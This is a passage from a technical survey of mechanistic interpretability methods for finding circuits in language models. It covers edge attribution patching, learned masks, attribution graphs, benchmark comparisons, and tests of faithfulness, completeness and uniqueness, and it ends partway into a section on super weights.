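In a real model, researchers have to choose what to interpolate. One version of EAP-IG mixes the clean and corrupted token embeddings and runs the rest of the model on the result. Another interpolates activations layer by layer, which multiplies the number of passes by the number of layers. *MIB* uses five interpolation points for both versions.

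Averaging can also reveal some backups. In the network from Gong and colleagues' proof, EAP misses the silent backup because its gradient is zero in the intact state. If the corrupted prompt silences both the backup and the primary set, both weaken together at the points in between, and the backup's score rises to 0.5. But if the backup has the same activation on both prompts, the first factor in its score, the difference in activation, is zero, so averaging can't reveal it.

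### Learning which edges to keep

ACDC tests each edge while the edges it hasn't yet deleted are still in place, whereas EAP scores every edge separately. A learned mask adjusts all the edges together. It works like the channel gates in image models, except that each gate controls one edge instead of a channel's whole output. The researcher then rounds the gates to 0 or 1.

Wei and colleagues applied one such method, DiscoGP, to two speech models. It learns gates for individual weights as well as edges, and minimises

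L = L(fidelity) + λ₁ L(complement) + λ₂ L(size).

The first term is low when the subnetwork gives the right answers, the second when the rest of the network does no better than guessing, and the third when most gates are closed. During training, the method adds random noise to each gate's underlying value and passes the result through a steep S-shaped function. This pushes the gates towards 0 or 1, so rounding them later has less effect.

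A search with so many adjustable gates can build a solution that the network had not learned. Wei and colleagues tested for this by running the same search on networks with random weights. The results below are for HuBERT, a speech model, classifying 15 vowels, where guessing would score about 7%.

| Network | Accuracy on new recordings |
|---|---|
| Full pretrained model with a trained output layer | 79.8% |
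| Subnetwork of the pretrained model | 89.2% |
| Subnetwork of an untrained model with a random output layer | 77.3% |

Wei and colleagues take the gap between the last two rows as evidence that pretraining left useful structure for the search to find. That seems right, but the search also reached 77.3% in an untrained network, so high accuracy alone is weak evidence that a subnetwork existed before the search. The pretrained subnetwork also beat the full model by more than nine points, which is a problem if it is meant to explain how the full model works. Masks that cover only edges have far fewer gates, which leaves less room for the search to create a subnetwork, but they also need to be tested on an untrained network.

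Learned masks use a lot of memory because training them requires storing a separate signal for every edge. *MIB* could run one mask-learning method, uniform gradient sampling, only on its two smallest language models.

### Following the flow without an intervention

The information flow routes method compares the vector that u writes with the total vector that v reads. If the two are similar, it keeps the edge from u to v, because the similarity suggests that u supplied much of what v received. The method uses no corrupted prompts or gradients.

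A unit u can contribute most of the input to another unit, v, without v using that contribution. Suppose v receives the vector (10, 1), where u contributed (10, 0) and a third unit, t, contributed (0, 1). Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, is 0.995 between v's input and u's contribution, and 0.10 between v's input and t's. If v responds only to the second coordinate, patching the edge from u does nothing, while patching the edge from t removes everything v uses. Ranking the edges by similarity would therefore put them in the wrong order.

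### Attribution graphs

Whole heads and MLP blocks are coarse nodes, since one block can do many unrelated things. In 2025 Anthropic researchers introduced attribution graphs, which divide the computation more finely. The researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP blocks using a large set of features, only a few of which are active on any one prompt. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as mentions of a particular place.

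To trace a prompt, the researchers substitute these features for the MLP blocks. They add an error node wherever the features fail to reproduce a block's output, and they fix the attention weights and the divisors in layer normalisation at the values they had in the original run. The input to each feature is then a plain sum, and

edge attribution = activation of the source × weight of its connection to the target.

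For example, suppose two earlier features have activations of 2 and 1 and connect to a target feature with weights of 0.5 and −0.3, so they contribute 1.0 and −0.3. If an error node contributes 0.4, the target's total input is 1.1. These figures are exact within the substitute network, whereas EAP has to extrapolate from a slope. Finally, the researchers prune the graph to the nodes and edges that most influence the output.

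The graph doesn't explain the error nodes, so in this example nobody knows what the 0.4 represents. It also doesn't explain the attention weights, which are held fixed. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads matter because they change where the name movers attend. A graph with fixed attention could show the name movers copying "Mary" to the output, but not why they attended to "Mary" instead of "John". The substitute network may also compute the same outputs differently from the original model, so researchers need to check a graph by changing the corresponding activations in the original.

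*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares recent circuit tracing with work from the 1990s that extracted simple state machines from recurrent neural networks. Both methods replace a network with something easier to read.

### How the methods compare

*MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark) tests methods on four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. For each method, the researchers keep the highest-ranked edges, give all the others their values from a corrupted prompt, and calculate

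f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty)).

Here m is the difference in logits between the right answer and the answer to the corrupted prompt, and "empty" means that every edge is corrupted. They repeat this for circuits that keep between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. The circuit-model distance, or CMD, is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, so lower is better. A method that recovered nothing with fewer than 2% of the edges and everything with more would have a CMD of about 0.02. Random edges score about 0.75, the value that results if a circuit with half of the edges still recovers nothing.

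The first column of results below comes from a small model in which the researchers planted a known circuit, and gives the AUC for ranking that circuit's edges above the others. The other columns give CMD.

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Easy science questions, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
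| Patching each edge separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, interpolated inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, interpolated activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Whole units, integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

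EAP-IG with interpolated inputs did best overall, but its margin over the other gradient methods is small and varies by task. The most surprising result is that patching each edge (second row), which measures exactly what EAP only estimates, did much worse on Qwen and on the planted circuit. This may be partly because the method is so slow that the researchers had to use fewer prompts. They also point out that the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. A more accurate score for each edge therefore doesn't guarantee a better set of edges.

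Methods that select whole units did poorly, but the benchmark puts them at a disadvantage by counting a unit as all its outgoing edges. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges, or 1.3% of the total, so it can't fit into a circuit limited to 1% of the edges. The result shows that edges give a more compact description, but it doesn't show that rankings of units pick the wrong ones.

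The benchmark's second measure, CPR, is the area under the same curve and is higher for circuits that outperform the full model. EAP-IG scored 1.85 on IOI in GPT-2 small, which is possible because a circuit can leave out parts that oppose the right answer, such as the negative name movers. CMD is the better measure for explaining how the model normally reaches its answer, since that explanation includes the opposing parts.

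*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a public competition that tested eight further methods on the benchmark. One team averaged the scores from three versions of EAP and a learned mask, which raised CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small from 1.85 to 2.43 and left CMD at 0.03.

A second team worked on how to choose edges after scoring them. Because some edges help on some prompts and hurt on others, the team recalculated the scores on resampled data, discarded edges whose scores had unstable signs, and controlled the share of helpful edges in the final set. This lowered CMD to 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, however, the method did worse than plain EAP, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.09.

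The third team scored whole paths from the input to the output instead of single edges. Its method matched the best result on IOI in GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02, but did much worse on the same task in Qwen, with a CMD of 0.57. Scoring whole paths comes closest to measuring which routes matter, but it doesn't yet work reliably across models.

### Tools and applications in 2026

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present CircuitKIT, a software library with 13 discovery algorithms, in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They have tested six of the algorithms on several families of models. These six include ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG, EAP-GP and a learned mask that needs no corrupted prompts. EAP-GP replaces EAP-IG's straight line between the clean and corrupted prompts with a path that adapts to the model's gradients, which takes about twice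 as much computation.

Much of the library is for preparing prompts, which Seth and colleagues consider the practical bottleneck. EAP subtracts activations position by position, so a clean prompt and its corrupted version must have the same number of tokens. By default, the library drops pairs whose token counts differ. It also checks beforehand whether the model can do the task and whether the two prompts produce different answers.

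CircuitKIT saves its results as scores for units or neurons, even when the algorithm worked with edges. Unit-level scores suit its main applications, such as pruning a model or fine-tuning selected parts, because those act on units. But anyone who wants to know which unit feeds which also needs the edge scores.

In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to do without corrupted prompts. They took 100 examples of a task, wrote each in five ways, and calculated the gradients of the loss, which measure how it would respond to small changes in the model's weights. They averaged the gradients over the five versions to reduce the influence of the wording. For each layer, they then used singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of the variation in the gradients. A head scores highly if the layer's gradients agree across examples and the head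 has a large share of those main directions.

On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the ten highest-scoring heads were all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. Ten heads chosen at random would include about two of the 26. EAP-IG did equally well, but it needs corrupted prompts. The decomposition matters, because ranking heads by the size of the same gradients did little better than chance.

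The evidence covers twelve tasks in two small models, and Zhang and colleagues still used corrupted prompts to check the rankings. The method also ranks units, not edges. A gradient with respect to the weights shows where a small change to the model would alter its performance, but the behaviour may currently come from somewhere else in the model.

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) applied edge methods to anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Nobody had already mapped this behaviour. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 100 questions, each with nine possible answers. Before each question, a sentence about a slot machine mentioned a low or high number, which was replaced by a string of Xs in the control prompts. Their metric was the logit of the right answer minus the logit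 of the answer that matched the irrelevant number.

They then kept the control prompt's activations in a circuit and gave everything else its activations from the prompt with the number. Across the models and the two kinds of number, EAP-IG had a CPR of 0.915 to 0.971, while integrated gradients for whole units had 0.602 to 0.714. (They capped f at 1, so these figures aren't comparable with the scores above 1 in *MIB*.)

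They also used the edge lists to compare circuits. Within each model, about two thirds of the top 5% of edges for low numbers were also in the top 5% for high numbers, and each circuit worked almost as well for the other kind of number. Base models and their instruction-tuned versions also shared about two thirds of their top edges, but their circuits didn't always transfer. For low numbers, the base Qwen model recovered 91.7% of the effect with its own top 5% of edges, but 29.1% with the list from its instruction-tuned version. Two lists can therefore share most of their edges and still differ in the ones that matter most.

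### How far large-scale tracing has come

In the Llama models that Owusu and colleagues studied, 5% of the edges is about 80,000. Researchers can use a circuit of that size to locate a behaviour and predict the effect of intervening on it, but the circuit is too large to read as an explanation. Smaller nodes such as features are easier to interpret individually, but there are many more of them, and each attribution graph covers a single prompt.

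Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (December 2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted over the previous year towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers need to monitor internal activations directly. Another is the need to investigate specific incidents of unwanted behaviour.

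Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Tracing can still be useful despite both changes, because investigating one incident requires finding what drove a particular decision, which is a much smaller task than explaining the whole model.

### What an edge list adds, and what it leaves open

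An edge list can show things that a ranking of units can't, such as which of two earlier units a later one depends on. Researchers can also use it to identify which inputs and readers to connect in a bypass test. They still need that test, because patching any edge along the chain network has the same effect, whether the edge leaves the computing unit or a relay.

Nor does a chain of important edges show that information travels along it. Suppose units u and t each send a number to unit v, and v passes both on as a pair: v = (u, t). Unit w reads only the second number and unit z reads only the first, and the output is y = w + z. On the clean prompt u and t are both 1, so y = 2. On the corrupted prompt both are 0. Patching any of the four edges into or out of v lowers y by 1, so every method that measures the effects of edges correctly will keep all four. The resulting graph contains four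 routes through v:

| Route | Both edges important? | Fall in y when only this route is cut |
|---|---|---|
| u → v → w | yes | 0 |
| u → v → z | yes | 1 |
| t → v → w | yes | 1 |
| t → v → z | yes | 0 |

The circuit made of these four edges reproduces the output perfectly, even though two of the routes through it carry no signal. Patching the edge from u to v can't show this, because it changes what v sends to both w and z. To test the route from u through v to w, a researcher has to calculate what v would output without u's signal and send that version only to w, while z receives v's normal output.

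## How can a proposed path be shown to be the right one?

A circuit can reproduce a network's output perfectly and still include routes that carry no signal, or leave out units that the network normally uses. Matching the output is therefore only one of the tests a proposed path has to pass. Wang and colleagues set out three tests for the circuit they traced in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, and later researchers have built on them.

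### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To run a circuit C on its own, a researcher ablates everything outside it. Let F(C) be the circuit's average margin between the right and the wrong name, and F(M) the margin of the full model M. Write C∖K for the circuit after the researcher also ablates a set K of its own units, and M∖K for the full model without the same set. The three scores are

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|,

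incompleteness for K = |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|,

minimality score of unit v, given K = |F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))|.

A circuit is faithful if the gap is small and complete if the incompleteness is small for every K. It is minimal if every unit v has a high score for at least one K.

Faithfulness isn't enough, because a faithful circuit can omit a duplicate unit. Suppose that either of two AND units, d₁ and d₂, can raise the output from 0.2 to 1.0. A circuit that contains only d₁ has a faithfulness gap of zero. But if we remove K = {d₁} from both the circuit and the full network, the circuit is empty and outputs 0.2, while the network still has d₂ and outputs 1.0. The incompleteness of 0.8 shows that the circuit is missing the duplicate. When the circuit includes both units, d₁ passes the minimality test even though removing it alone changes nothing, because removing it after K = {d₂} lowers the output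 by 0.8.

Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads and kept 87% of the full model's margin (the margin was 3.56 and the faithfulness gap was 0.46). Every head had a minimality score of at least 1% of the full margin for some K. The completeness result was much weaker. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only some. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small scores, but adding heads to K one at a time to maximize the score raised it to 3.09, almost the entire margin. These sets mixed heads with different roles, so it's unclear what the circuit lacks.

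They also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that oppose the right answer. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but tests on random sets and whole classes of heads were enough to show that it was incomplete. A researcher who compared the two circuits by faithfulness alone would have chosen the worse explanation.

### Sufficiency and necessity

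Running a circuit alone tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, and removing it from the full network tests whether it is necessary. Neither property implies the other. The duplicate d₁ is sufficient but not necessary. In the branched network, where p copies a, q copies b and a later unit computes the AND of p and q, p is necessary but can't produce the behaviour without q.

Many later researchers use "completeness" to mean only that removing the circuit destroys the behaviour, which corresponds to the case K = C in Wang and colleagues' definition. Testing this takes one experiment instead of a search through subsets, but it can miss problems that appear only when part of the circuit is removed.

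*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) distinguishes four ways to test a circuit with a clean and a corrupted prompt.

| Prompt | What the researcher changes | Expected result for a correct circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | gives the circuit corrupted activations | performance collapses |
| Clean | gives everything else corrupted activations | performance survives |
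| Corrupted | gives the circuit clean activations | performance recovers |
| Corrupted | gives everything else clean activations | performance stays poor |

The tests in the two middle rows both measure sufficiency, but they can give different results. When a researcher inserts clean activations into a corrupted run, the clean signal can leave the circuit through edges outside it. Corrupting all of those edges prevents this.

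### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Whether a test finds an edge also depends on how the receiving unit combines its inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways it can do so. A unit that acts as an AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes separately.

Their toy circuit has one of each:

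B₁ = A₁ AND A₂, B₂ = A₃ OR A₄, C = B₁ + B₂.

Suppose every A is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Then C is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. A researcher can corrupt one edge in the clean run, or restore one edge in the corrupted run.

| Edge | Fall in C when corrupted | Rise in C when restored | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ → B₁ | 1 | 0 | AND |
| A₂ → B₁ | 1 | 0 | AND |
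| A₃ → B₂ | 0 | 1 | OR |
| A₄ → B₂ | 0 | 1 | OR |
| B₁ → C | 1 | 1 | ADDER |
| B₂ → C | 1 | 1 | ADDER |

Corrupting finds the AND and ADDER edges but misses both OR edges, because A₄ keeps B₂ at 1 when A₃ is missing. Restoring finds the OR and ADDER edges but misses both AND edges, because A₁ can't activate B₁ without A₂. Edges that only corrupting finds are therefore AND edges, edges that only restoring finds are OR edges, and edges that both find are ADDER edges.

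This comparison can also help distinguish a computing unit from a relay. In the direct network, the edges from a and b into u are AND edges, so u must be combining the features. In the chain network, the AND edges lead into e, and the single edge from e to u passes both tests. Removing u can't distinguish these networks, but testing the edges into u in both directions can. A unit that transforms a single input would still look like a relay.

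Most search algorithms only test what happens when parts of the network are corrupted. In a one-layer toy transformer with an OR gate, a greedy search and a learned mask each found one of the gate's two inputs, while edge attribution patching (EAP) found neither.

Chen and colleagues then combined both tests in GPT-2 small. They checked the classification by removing one or two edges into the same unit. Removing two AND edges did about as much harm as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges did much more harm than removing one. Removing one OR edge did little harm, but this result is partly circular, since they had labelled an edge OR because corrupting it had little effect.

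In comparisons on three tasks, using circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges, removing the combined circuits damaged the model more than removing circuits of the same size found by corrupting alone. Repeated searches for combined circuits also gave more similar results. When run alone, the two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, except that the combined circuits did better with EAP. On the IOI task, AND gates usually received input from heads with different roles, such as S-inhibition and induction heads. OR gates almost always received input from heads with the same role, which fits the idea that those heads can replace one another.

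The classification depends on where the researcher sets the cut-off. If the search that corrupts edges returns a larger set than the search that restores them, some ADDER edges will look like AND edges. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by using sets of equal size. Their theory also assumes that each gate feeds the output directly. In the toy circuit, for example, they include both OR edges and one AND edge in the set that must be removed to destroy the behaviour, but removing the two edges into C is enough. They acknowledge that the gates are mostly a theoretical contribution so far, because using them hardly improves faithfulness.

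One practical use is unlearning, where a developer wants to remove one behaviour and keep another. *CLUE* (2025) treats ADDER gates as OR gates in the circuit to forget and as AND gates in the circuit to keep. Both choices are cautious because disabling an OR gate requires cutting all its inputs, and protecting an AND gate requires preserving all of them.

### Hidden causes and broken chains

Philosophers have long known that removing a cause doesn't always remove its effect. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it instead. Philosophers call Billy's throw a preempted cause. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that backup heads are also preempted causes, and that a researcher won't find them without first removing the heads that normally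 act.

If the backup takes over completely, removing either unit alone has no effect, so a researcher who removes one unit at a time may find neither. In the network from Gong and colleagues' proof, for example, the behaviour has strength q + (1 − q)b, which equals q OR b when the primary unit q and the backup b are each 0 or 1. Restoring therefore finds both units, but it doesn't show which one produced the behaviour in the intact model. Path patching can find the active heads first, because it freezes the other heads so that the backups can't respond. Conditional co-ablation can then find the backups.

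A chain of important units is not necessarily an important path, because dependence is not transitive. A can affect B and B can affect C even though A makes no difference to C. For example, if a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and ducks, the boulder makes the hiker duck and ducking saves the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

For example, let a and b each be 0 or 1, and let

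v = 3b + a, y = min(1, ReLU(v − 2)).

| a, b | v | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a and b are both 1, removing a lowers v from 4 to 3, and removing v lowers y from 1 to 0. But y equals b on every input, so a never affects y. A researcher who linked the two strong local effects into the path a → v → y would wrongly conclude that a affects y through v.

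In the hiker's case, suppose the boulder a sets both the threat t and the ducking d, so that t = d = a, and survival is y = 1 − ReLU(t − d). Removing a leaves y at 1 because the threat and the ducking disappear together. Cutting only the path a → d → y leaves the threat in place but stops the hiker from ducking, so y falls to 0. Removing a has no effect on y in either network, but path patching shows that the path through d affects y while the path through v does not.

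Mueller cites conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that guarantee transitivity in a chain A → B → C. A must be able to set B to every value B can take, and every path from A to C must run through B. The first network fails the first condition because a can't move v from 4 to 0. The hiker's network fails the second because the threat bypasses the ducking. Mueller expects most units in neural networks to fail these conditions, because many other units influence each one and many paths bypass it.

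Requiring every unit to affect the final output has the opposite drawback, because it can leave out the steps that build an important unit. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a small language model, included a feature that promotes the next item but no features that feed into it. Mueller repeated the search using that feature's activation as the metric instead of the model's answer, and found a chain of features that detect single numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. He recommends keeping some local causes like these, but treating each edge as evidence only about the two units it connects.

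### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit may pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to test every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

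Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that has no effect, because the count doesn't require circuits to be minimal. But Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the sparsest circuits still did not single out one explanation. When they increased the size of each hidden layer from two to five neurons, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

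In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) learned a mask for the IOI task in GPT-2, then looked for an alternative by learning another with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The two subnetworks had 1,158 and 1,289 edges but shared only 96 (about 46 would be expected by chance). With all other edges set to zero, each subnetwork ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They also found a subnetwork with three edges, and could forbid any one of those edges and still find another subnetwork that worked.

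They conclude that the model contains several mechanisms that each support the task in normal operation, rather than backups that become active only after an ablation, but one of their own results casts doubt on this. After they removed the first subnetwork from the full model, accuracy fell to 46.2%, roughly chance, although 1,193 of the second subnetwork's 1,289 edges were still in place. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial, or the rest of the model, unless silenced, interferes with the second subnetwork. The experiments show that very different subnetworks can do the task alone, but not that the intact model uses each of them independently.

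Different lists of edges can also describe the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, using tokens that were rare or common in the training data. The lists differed, but edges found for only one frequency range also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, they trained small transformers to use two different rules, and their tests detected the difference.

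Makou and colleagues also found that a common shortcut hides such differences. If a researcher keeps all the outgoing edges of every selected unit, instead of only the selected edges, the circuit's accuracy can rise by up to 85 percentage points. A claim about edges therefore needs a test that keeps only those edges. Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select.

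Circuit searches can give stable results. *Certified Circuits* (2026) searched for circuits in image classifiers with 40 random seeds and found an average overlap of 0.973 between the resulting circuits. But a stable method can make the same mistake every time. In Chen, Yang and colleagues' experiments, EAP's circuits varied least between runs, but according to their analysis, it misses every OR edge.

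How much uniqueness matters depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues point out that any circuit that works is enough for predicting or controlling a network. But a researcher who claims that the network produced its answer through a particular path has to rule out the alternatives.

### Comparison with random subnetworks

A circuit's high score means little until a researcher knows how well other subnetworks of the same size would do. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a circuit of six of the model's 16 attention heads classified particle jets with an AUC of 0.953. Random sets of six heads averaged 0.869, and eight of 200 did at least as well as the circuit. The circuit did better than most random sets, but its score is much less impressive than it would be if they performed at chance.

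Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned such comparisons into statistical tests. They examined two circuits built into models on purpose and four that researchers had found in trained models. Three of the tests are strict:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outscore each other on an example.
- Independence: after the circuit's removal, the remaining network's scores are statistically unrelated to the full model's.
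- Minimality: removing any edge matters more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing program documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year | fail | fail | fail |

The equivalence test is strict because a circuit that scores slightly below the model on every example fails it. For the equivalence and independence tests, passing is weaker evidence than failing, since a test can miss a real difference and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens. The IOI and later-year circuits failed the minimality test, and Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and half of the later-year circuit's without much loss of faithfulness.

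All four discovered circuits did much better when compared with random subnetworks. The IOI and later-year circuits reproduced the model's behaviour more closely than random subnetworks with 90% as many edges as the full model. This is less demanding than it sounds, because if a behaviour needs 20 particular edges, a random 90% of the network's edges includes all of them only about 12% of the time. Removing each circuit also did more harm than removing a random set of the same size from the rest of the model.

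Circuit size affects comparisons of researchers' conclusions as well as comparisons of scores. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared thousands of defensible ways to run the same kind of circuit analysis. With circuit size held fixed, two analyses placed the behaviour in different bands of layers 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. When the comparison pooled all sizes, random circuits seemed more consistent, only because a large random circuit touches every unit and so always leads to the same conclusion.

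A path claim needs a comparison with circuits for other behaviours as well as with random sets of units, because removing a circuit can do more harm than removing random units even if the circuit isn't specific to its behaviour. Li and Subramani found that removing the units that recurred across a task's examples did more harm than removing random units of the same total size, but one task's units mattered about as much to other tasks. If an algorithm selected the path, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same algorithm on a copy of the network with random weights, as Wei and colleagues did with their speech models.

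### New inputs

A circuit can fit the prompts used to find it but fail on others. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) varied features of a task, such as active and passive sentences, and searched for a circuit on each version. These circuits often failed on other versions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits for tracking which items belong together depended on the items' positions. Circuits for neighbouring positions shared 60–76% of their edges, while those for the first and eighth positions shared only 41% and worked less well when swapped.

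Makou and colleagues found different circuits that worked on each other's inputs, but the circuits here often did not. Comparing edge lists alone would not have distinguished these two cases. A researcher should therefore keep some prompts out of the search, including prompts with different wording or structure, and test the circuit on them.

New inputs can also test the explanation. If GPT-2 small finds the right name by detecting which name is repeated, repeating the right name too should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. This result supports the explanation of what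 information the path carries, but it doesn't identify the units on the path.

Averages can hide failures on individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit reproduced the model's margin well on average but greatly overshot or undershot it on many prompts. The faithfulness score also depends on whether margins are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. If the full model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2, dividing the average margins gives 80%, while averaging the per-prompt scores of 50% and 200% gives 125%. Reporting the spread across prompts avoids this ambiguity.

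### A second replacement value

The 87% faithfulness of the IOI circuit also depends on how Wang and colleagues ablated the rest of the model. They replaced whole heads with their mean activations and treated each token position separately. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of whole heads, the score rose, and its median was well above 100% in the version that best matched the proposed circuit. Scores were lower when they used resampled activations instead of means, or ignored token positions. Across the combinations they tried, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

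Measurement error does not explain all of these differences. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that calculates the share of preceding characters that are x's. One edge carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The edge seems essential under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but unnecessary under resampling, which leaves it intact. When the researchers used the same kind of replacement both to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three algorithms they tested recovered it perfectly.

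The values that replace ablated activations help define the behaviour under study. In the IOI task, averages over similar prompts preserve the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Zero ablation removes that information too, so the circuit also has to include whatever makes the model produce a name.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of small groups of neurons in three families of language models, and zero ablation and resampling gave entirely different results for the same neurons. On the IOI and later-year tasks, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues found that replacing the whole model's activations with those from similar prompts did less harm than replacing only the circuit's. This effect disappeared with zero ablation. Perhaps some parts outside the circuit oppose the right answer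 and do more harm when the circuit no longer balances them.

A researcher should repeat the main tests with at least one other replacement value, such as resampled activations if the first tests used means. If the results differ, the researcher should find out what information one replacement preserves and the other removes, then decide whether the claimed path is supposed to supply it.

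## Do language models contain single units that everything depends on?

Most of the removals described so far damaged one behaviour. Some researchers report that a language model with billions of weights can stop producing sensible text after losing a single weight or a few neurons. If any part of a language model is a critical unit, it should be one of these weights or neurons.

### One weight among billions

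Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found such a weight in Llama-7B. It belongs to an MLP block's down-projection, the matrix that turns the activations of the block's neurons into the vector that the block adds to the residual stream:

yⱼ = Σₖ Wⱼₖ xₖ.

Here xₖ is the activation of neuron k and yⱼ is entry j of the vector, so the weight Wⱼₖ is a single edge from one neuron to one entry of the stream. In Llama-7B, the "super weight" connects neuron 7003 to entry 3968 in layer 2, counting layers from 0.

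Yu and colleagues set this weight to zero and measured accuracy on seven tests. They also measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average log loss per token. A model that guessed evenly among 1,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 1,000.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity, WikiText-2 | Perplexity, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.67 | 7.08 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 | 764 |
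| Without the 7,000 largest other weights | 69.2% | 6.08 | 7.57 |
| Without the super weight, but with its activation restored | 50.1% | 721 | 476 |

Removing the weight raised perplexity by a factor of about 214 on WikiText-2 and 108 on C4. The paper's abstract reports an increase of three orders of magnitude, which is true of some other models but not of these figures. The damaged model favoured commas, full stops and words like "the". After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

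Yu and colleagues found this weight by running a single prompt, without testing billions of weights. They looked for a layer where both the input and the output of the down-projection contained one extreme value. If xₖ and Wⱼₖ are both far larger than the other values, their product makes up almost all of yⱼ, so the weight to test is the one that connects the extreme input to the extreme output. The models they list have between one and six such weights, and the instruction-tuned versions they examined had them in the same places as the original models.

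### Removing the weight but restoring its activation

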